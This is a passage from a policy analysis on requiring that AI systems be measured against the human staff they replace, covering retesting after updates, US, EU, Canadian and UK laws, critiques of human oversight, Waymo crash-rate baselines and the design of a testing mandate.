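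A poor result from an old model is weak evidence that a current system would do worse than the staff. But a good result can't be assumed to hold after an update either, because the update can make the system worse at one part of the job while improving it at the rest. The employer may also run a cheaper model than the one the supplier demonstrated. So the employer needs to test the version and settings that customers will encounter.

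### Changes that call for a new test

Repeating the whole handover after every small change would make improvement very slow, so the size of the test should match the change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a cheaper one from the same supplier | Shadow test, then all live stages |
| New power to act, such as issuing refunds | Stress test on dangerous cases, then all live stages for that task |
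| New instructions or reference documents | Stored test contacts, then a 5% live share |
| New file format, phone system or source of data | Short shadow test |
| New product, country, language or type of customer | Shadow test and live stages for the new contacts |
| New rule for passing contacts to staff | Live comparison of the whole service |

The stored test contacts make most of this affordable. The desk can keep several hundred, with the staff's graded answers, and run each new version of the system on them within hours. It pays for the staff's answers only once, though it should replace some of the contacts every few months so that the set still resembles what customers write. The supplier should never see the test contacts, because it could then tune the system to them.

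Suppliers sometimes alter a model without notice. If the desk runs the same contacts through the system every night, a sudden shift in the answers can reveal the change. The manager can then ask what changed and move more customers back to the staff until the new version has passed.

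## Proposals to make comparison compulsory

An employer can follow all these steps voluntarily, but hardly any law requires them. Existing rules make organisations disclose their use of AI, test the AI without comparing it to people, or keep a person involved in the decision. Very few require proof that the AI performs at least as well as people, and only that requirement needs a human baseline.

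| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Main demand | Role of human performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (US) | In committee in both houses | Testing, with a summary for the regulator | The company evaluates the old process but need not beat it |
| Memo M-25-21 (US federal agencies) | In force | Testing, monitoring and human oversight | No measured baseline |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | In force | Published impact assessment, and a human final decision where the impact is high | No measured baseline |
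| AI Act (EU) | In force, but with a delay proposed for its high-risk duties | Testing and human oversight of high-risk systems | No measured baseline |
| SB 1120 (California) | In force since January 2025 | A clinician decides whether to deny care | No measured baseline |
| Automated Vehicles Act (Great Britain) | Passed in 2024, with the safety principles still in draft | Vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Human performance is the standard |

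### Rules on testing and disclosure

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover automated decisions that affect people's access to things like health care, housing, jobs and credit. It would apply mainly to companies with more than $50 million in average annual receipts or data on more than a million people. Before automating such a decision, a company would have to evaluate the existing process. The evaluation would have to include "a description of the baseline process being enhanced or replaced" and any known failures.

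An insurer could probably comply by writing that its staff were slow and sometimes made mistakes, without measuring how often. The bill also asks companies to compare the system's performance in tests with its performance in use, but not with the staff's performance. All these duties apply only "to the extent possible". A company could keep its evaluation of the old process in its own files, because the bill does not require companies to report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), though the FTC could add that requirement.

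According to LegiScan, the Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) has been in committee since June 2025, and the House version since that September. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. Even if one became law, the FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later.

US federal agencies already have to follow a memo on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the memo and its predecessor to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. The 2024 predecessor, M-24-10, asked agencies to support the expected benefit of an AI system with metrics or, where they could not quantify it, to explain why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. This came close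 to requiring a comparison, but an agency could comply by arguing that AI was better suited without testing it.

M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025. Agencies that use "high-impact" AI must test it before use, monitor it, provide human oversight and disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They had a year to document that they complied. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* explains that AI is presumed to be high-impact if it affects a patient's diagnosis or the allocation of care under public insurance. Medicare's WISeR pilot would therefore probably qualify.

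The Federation of American Scientists notes that M-25-21 gives agencies more discretion, which makes consistent implementation harder. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes each agency's chief AI officer as an advocate for AI who must also reduce the risks of high-impact uses. An officer with both duties has a reason not to search thoroughly for evidence that staff performed better than the AI system.

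Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they use an automated system. In the assessment's questionnaire, departments report whether they considered a process without automation and why they preferred automation, but they can answer without having measured how well either option performs.

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for high-risk systems, including those that sort emergency patients or decide who gets public benefits. Suppliers must test these systems and state their accuracy, but the Act does not require the systems to be as accurate as the nurses or officials they replace. Suppliers of ordinary customer service chatbots generally only have to make sure people are told that they are dealing with AI. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed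 delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

### Rules on consulting staff and reporting job cuts

Employment law gives staff some chance to ask for evidence. In Britain, an employer that plans at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult staff representatives about ways to avoid them. German employers must inform the works council, which represents employees, when they plan to introduce AI. Consultation can bring out facts that management has missed, as when Commonwealth Bank's union reported that calls were rising. But neither duty requires the employer to run a test, so representatives may have no evidence to question.

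A duty that depends on redundancies also misses employers who replace staff by not filling vacancies. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would reveal more of these cases by making large employers report layoffs due to AI and positions they left empty because of it. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, also from 2025, would make companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI and transfer them to a person on request. An employer could obey both without finding out whether its AI does the work as well as the staff did. Other legislatures may have considered making employers compare AI with workers before replacing them, but the best-known proposals concentrate on notice, job counts and access to a person.

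### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

California's SB 1120 instead allows only a licensed clinician to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, whatever the insurer's AI recommends. Arizona and Texas passed similar laws in 2025. These laws rely on the clinician to notice when the AI is wrong.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people mostly can't provide what these policies expect. They may follow bad recommendations and override good ones. The policies then create a false sense of security, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who approves its decisions. The employee may also take the blame for errors they had little chance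 of catching.

Time pressure makes this worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. A reviewer who handles 120 denials in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, hardly enough to read a long medical file.

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with the public's approval. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, because the people affected would no longer have to show that the algorithm had harmed them to get it examined.

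Reviewers may still be useful, despite the strong case against relying on them. Employees at Michigan's unemployment agency probably prevented some of the software's false accusations, though they missed many others. It would be equally careless to trust reviewers or remove them without evidence.

A law could instead require insurers to measure how many of the system's errors their reviewers correct. If an insurer secretly added 100 wrong recommendations to its reviewers' normal work and they corrected 30, it couldn't claim that a doctor's signature protects patients from most of the system's errors. The insurer would need to stop any decisions based on the added recommendations from taking effect.

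Under Green's proposal, an agency could justify an algorithm as appropriate without showing that it outperforms the staff. Public approval suits a welfare office better than a private insurer, for which a regulator would probably have to decide. Officials can also write a justification as mechanically as they approve a recommendation, so the rule would have to specify what counts as evidence.

### The careful and competent driver

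Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than these laws by making human performance the legal standard. The transport secretary must write safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles can use the roads. In writing them, the secretary must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer than they would be without the vehicles.

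The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes how the government chose this standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three options: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and the average driver. All their respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on how much safer. In a later consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

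The department considers this standard higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The draft says that any comparison with human drivers should use data that comes from similar places and circumstances and represents British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This defines the human comparison group more precisely than most employers do.

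However, the draft does not require a measured comparison before a vehicle goes on the road. The standard is whether the vehicle behaves like a careful driver, for example by anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions. British trials are too small to produce enough data, risk varies between types of road, and collision figures become available only after the vehicles are in use.

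These are good reasons, but they depend on the department's belief that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but a vehicle could pass every test of ordinary driving and then fail in a rare situation that no human would find difficult. The Act partly addresses this by requiring an annual report on how the vehicles perform, including whether they meet its two aims, so the comparison of results comes after authorisation.

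The UK consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final principles to go to Parliament in 2027. A draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same standard and could come into force early that year.

### How researchers compute a driver baseline

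Crash data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, show how hard it is to turn such a standard into a number. The most useful independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers' main difficulty was that, for most of that period, companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless vehicle, while human drivers often don't report even serious damage to the police. The researchers started with 977 incidents from all companies and removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or happened while the vehicle was being driven manually. They then read the remaining descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22% of those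 cases.

The researchers then divided crashes by miles driven. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for this, so they had to leave out its competitors. For human drivers, they used police records and official mileage estimates for the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Crashes | 64 | 900,509 |
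| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had driven too little there for this to mean much. Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently among the cities, but weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there would still leave a reduction of about two-thirds.

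Waymo's own comparison covered 271 million miles by June 2026 and showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For San Francisco, the human crash rate it uses as a baseline is more than five times the one used by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
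| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes, and adjusting for this would raise the IIHS figure from 1.27 to about 1.87. Most of the rest probably comes from location. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the county and gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach matches the case mix better but depends more on statistical adjustments. Waymo's crash rate is still 47% lower under the comparison least favourable to it, which sets Waymo's count of its own crashes against the IIHS human rate.

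### Disputes over the driver baseline

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo calls its taxis "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That claim is about crashes with serious injuries. According to IIHS figures, Waymo is about three times safer when all crashes that people would report to the police are counted. Both claims can be true, but Waymo's sounds as if it covers every kind of crash.

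The British law also doesn't use the average driver as its standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that their baseline includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects how people drive rather than how well they could. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, or 2.03 times per million miles, Waymo's crash rate would still be 37% lower than theirs. If the IIHS researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still be 37% lower than the average driver's. But if both were true, Waymo's rate would be 26% higher than the careful driver's. The evidence that Waymo beats the average driver is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it meets the British standard.

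Some crashes may be missed because the companies write the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to judge which crashes people would report to the police. The model labelled 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as not reportable, because the description never mentioned the police. A police visit does not prove that a crash was serious, and the IIHS researchers also used other information, such as airbag deployment. Even so, a baseline that relies on the company's own account is open to bias.

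A separate problem with injury figures is that driverless cars often travel empty. Among crashes above a fixed level of severity, Jang found injuries in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When only driverless cars with passengers were counted, the first figure rose to 44%. About 42% of the gap therefore arose because some driverless cars had nobody inside to injure, which is a real benefit but not evidence of better driving.

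Some researchers have changed the group of drivers they compare the AI system with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Better cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

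Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be the best comparison group for a claim about replacement, because Waymo takes over their work. The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire fleet and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects this finding. Waymo says there are no public data on these drivers' crashes and mileage that would allow a full comparison.

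Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman estimates that Waymo will have to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how it compares. The IIHS figures support this. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in its 50 million miles, so having none is weak evidence that it is safer. In a billion miles the human rate would produce about 22, and a total of 11 would be clearly lower.

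American companies have had to report driverless crashes since 2021, but not their mileage, so researchers can compare driverless and human crash rates only for the company that volunteers its mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that incident reports can reveal safety problems, but a comparison also needs a count of the opportunities for incidents. An insurance regulator would likewise have to collect all the AI's decisions as well as the complaints about them.

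### Objections to a mandate

If an AI system is better than people, requiring a test first allows errors that the system would have prevented. The Department for Transport uses this argument against setting a standard higher than that of a careful driver, because a higher standard would delay vehicles that could make the roads safer. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a critic of this argument, who says a drug company can't avoid the rules for trials by arguing that patients would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling.

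Whether a comparison should be compulsory depends on how confident people can be in the system beforehand. Suppose a triage system has a 70% chance of preventing 40 serious errors a year and a 30% chance of causing 60. Using it for all patients immediately would prevent ten errors a year on average. A hospital could instead test it on half its patients for six months, then keep it only if it reduces errors. If the test result is correct, this would prevent an average of about 16 errors in the first year and 28 in each later year. But if the system were 95% likely to be beneficial, immediate use would prevent 35 errors in the first year, compared with 28 if the hospital tested it first. Testing first would then take more than two further years to catch up.

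Delay is therefore a good objection where strong evidence already exists, and a mandate should accept that evidence. The objection is much weaker for a new system. And half the patients use the system during the test, so they don't have to wait for it to end.

A more practical problem is that small companies have too few customer contacts to run a test quickly. A shop that receives 50 contacts a day would need 336 days to collect the 16,800 required for a test with a two-point margin. Only large companies could manage such a test alone, so a mandate might protect them from competition. But twenty such shops with the same AI system could share a test and finish it in 17 days. The supplier could organise this, and each shop would then need only a short check that its own customers are similar. The Algorithmic Accountability Act instead exempts many small companies. That is simpler, but a small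 clinic's triage system can harm a patient as much as a large one's.

Companies may also design tests that their systems will pass, for example by using new recruits as the baseline, selecting easy cases or repeating the test until it gives the result they want. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Testing on randomly chosen live cases makes such cheating harder, because the system can't easily detect which cases are part of the test. It also helps if somebody else repeats the analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* includes the complaint that only Waymo's researchers had done some of the comparisons, although others had the data. The IIHS study, a later independent check, also found a large reduction.

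Some critics, such as Streetsblog USA in *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), object that the human baseline is too low. A law that only requires AI to match current staff could allow a system that mishandles a quarter of calls because the tax agency's employees mishandle as many. It could also reward an employer for letting its service decline before the test.

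A higher standard avoids this but can exclude systems that would reduce harm. Suppose average drivers crash four times per million miles, careful drivers twice and a new vehicle three times. A strict reading of the British standard would keep the vehicle off the road and leave the driving to average drivers, who crash more often. The best solution may be to require a system both to outperform the people it would actually replace and to meet a minimum level of safety that does not depend on their performance. If it meets only one requirement, the regulator could approve it for a limited period while its supplier improves it.

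The last common objection is trade secrecy. Companies may reasonably refuse to publish their software or training data, but a comparison requires only the version tested, the number and type of cases, the results on each side and the scoring rules. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes without revealing how its software works. Published results can still reveal to competitors how much work a company handles, so a regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish the rates. The facts of each error should not be secret. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash descriptions they read had redactions and that companies had removed some descriptions entirely.

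### Designing a mandate

These objections are a reason to require more evidence for AI systems that could do more harm. A single rule for all AI systems would be too strict for a shop's chatbot or too lax for a hospital's triage system.

| Possible harm | Example | Evidence the law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse | Answering delivery questions | Published results for the system and the staff, with no approval needed |
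| Moderate | Refusing refunds or small claims | A randomised comparison under a published protocol, which the employer may run |
| Severe or hard to reverse | Refusing medical care or sorting emergency patients | An independent test, a margin set by the regulator and provisional approval |

The size of a single payment is a poor guide to the harm a wrong decision causes. A wrongly refused £400 benefit may leave a family without food, while a company may hardly notice the loss of £4,000. The duty to compare should also depend on the share of decisions the system makes alone, not on redundancies. It has to apply while the staff are still there, or nobody can measure their performance as a baseline.

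Independent testers would cost more than internal ones, and they are independent only if the company can't choose the one most likely to pass its system. A regulator could assign testers from an approved list and charge the companies a fee. For moderate risks, it may be enough for employers to run the test and for the regulator to re-grade a random sample of cases.

Publishing the protocol in advance is cheaper and probably prevents more abuse than any other single rule. A public register could list every planned test, with the human baseline, the main outcome and the margin. The employer would have to report the result even if the system failed, so it could not run five tests and announce only the best. Somebody would have to review the protocols, however, because a register that accepted any test would give a company official-looking support for a bad one.

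Provisional approval is the best way to deal with delay, and health services already use versions of it, such as NICE's three-year conditional approval of DERM and Utah's prescribing pilots. A regulator could let a system handle a limited share of cases while people handle a random share of similar cases, and extend the approval as results arrive. The main danger is that temporary approval becomes permanent because the employer has dismissed its staff and the regulator is reluctant to leave customers without a service. The approval should therefore expire automatically unless the employer delivers the comparison on time. Until it does, the employer should have to keep enough trained people to take the work back.
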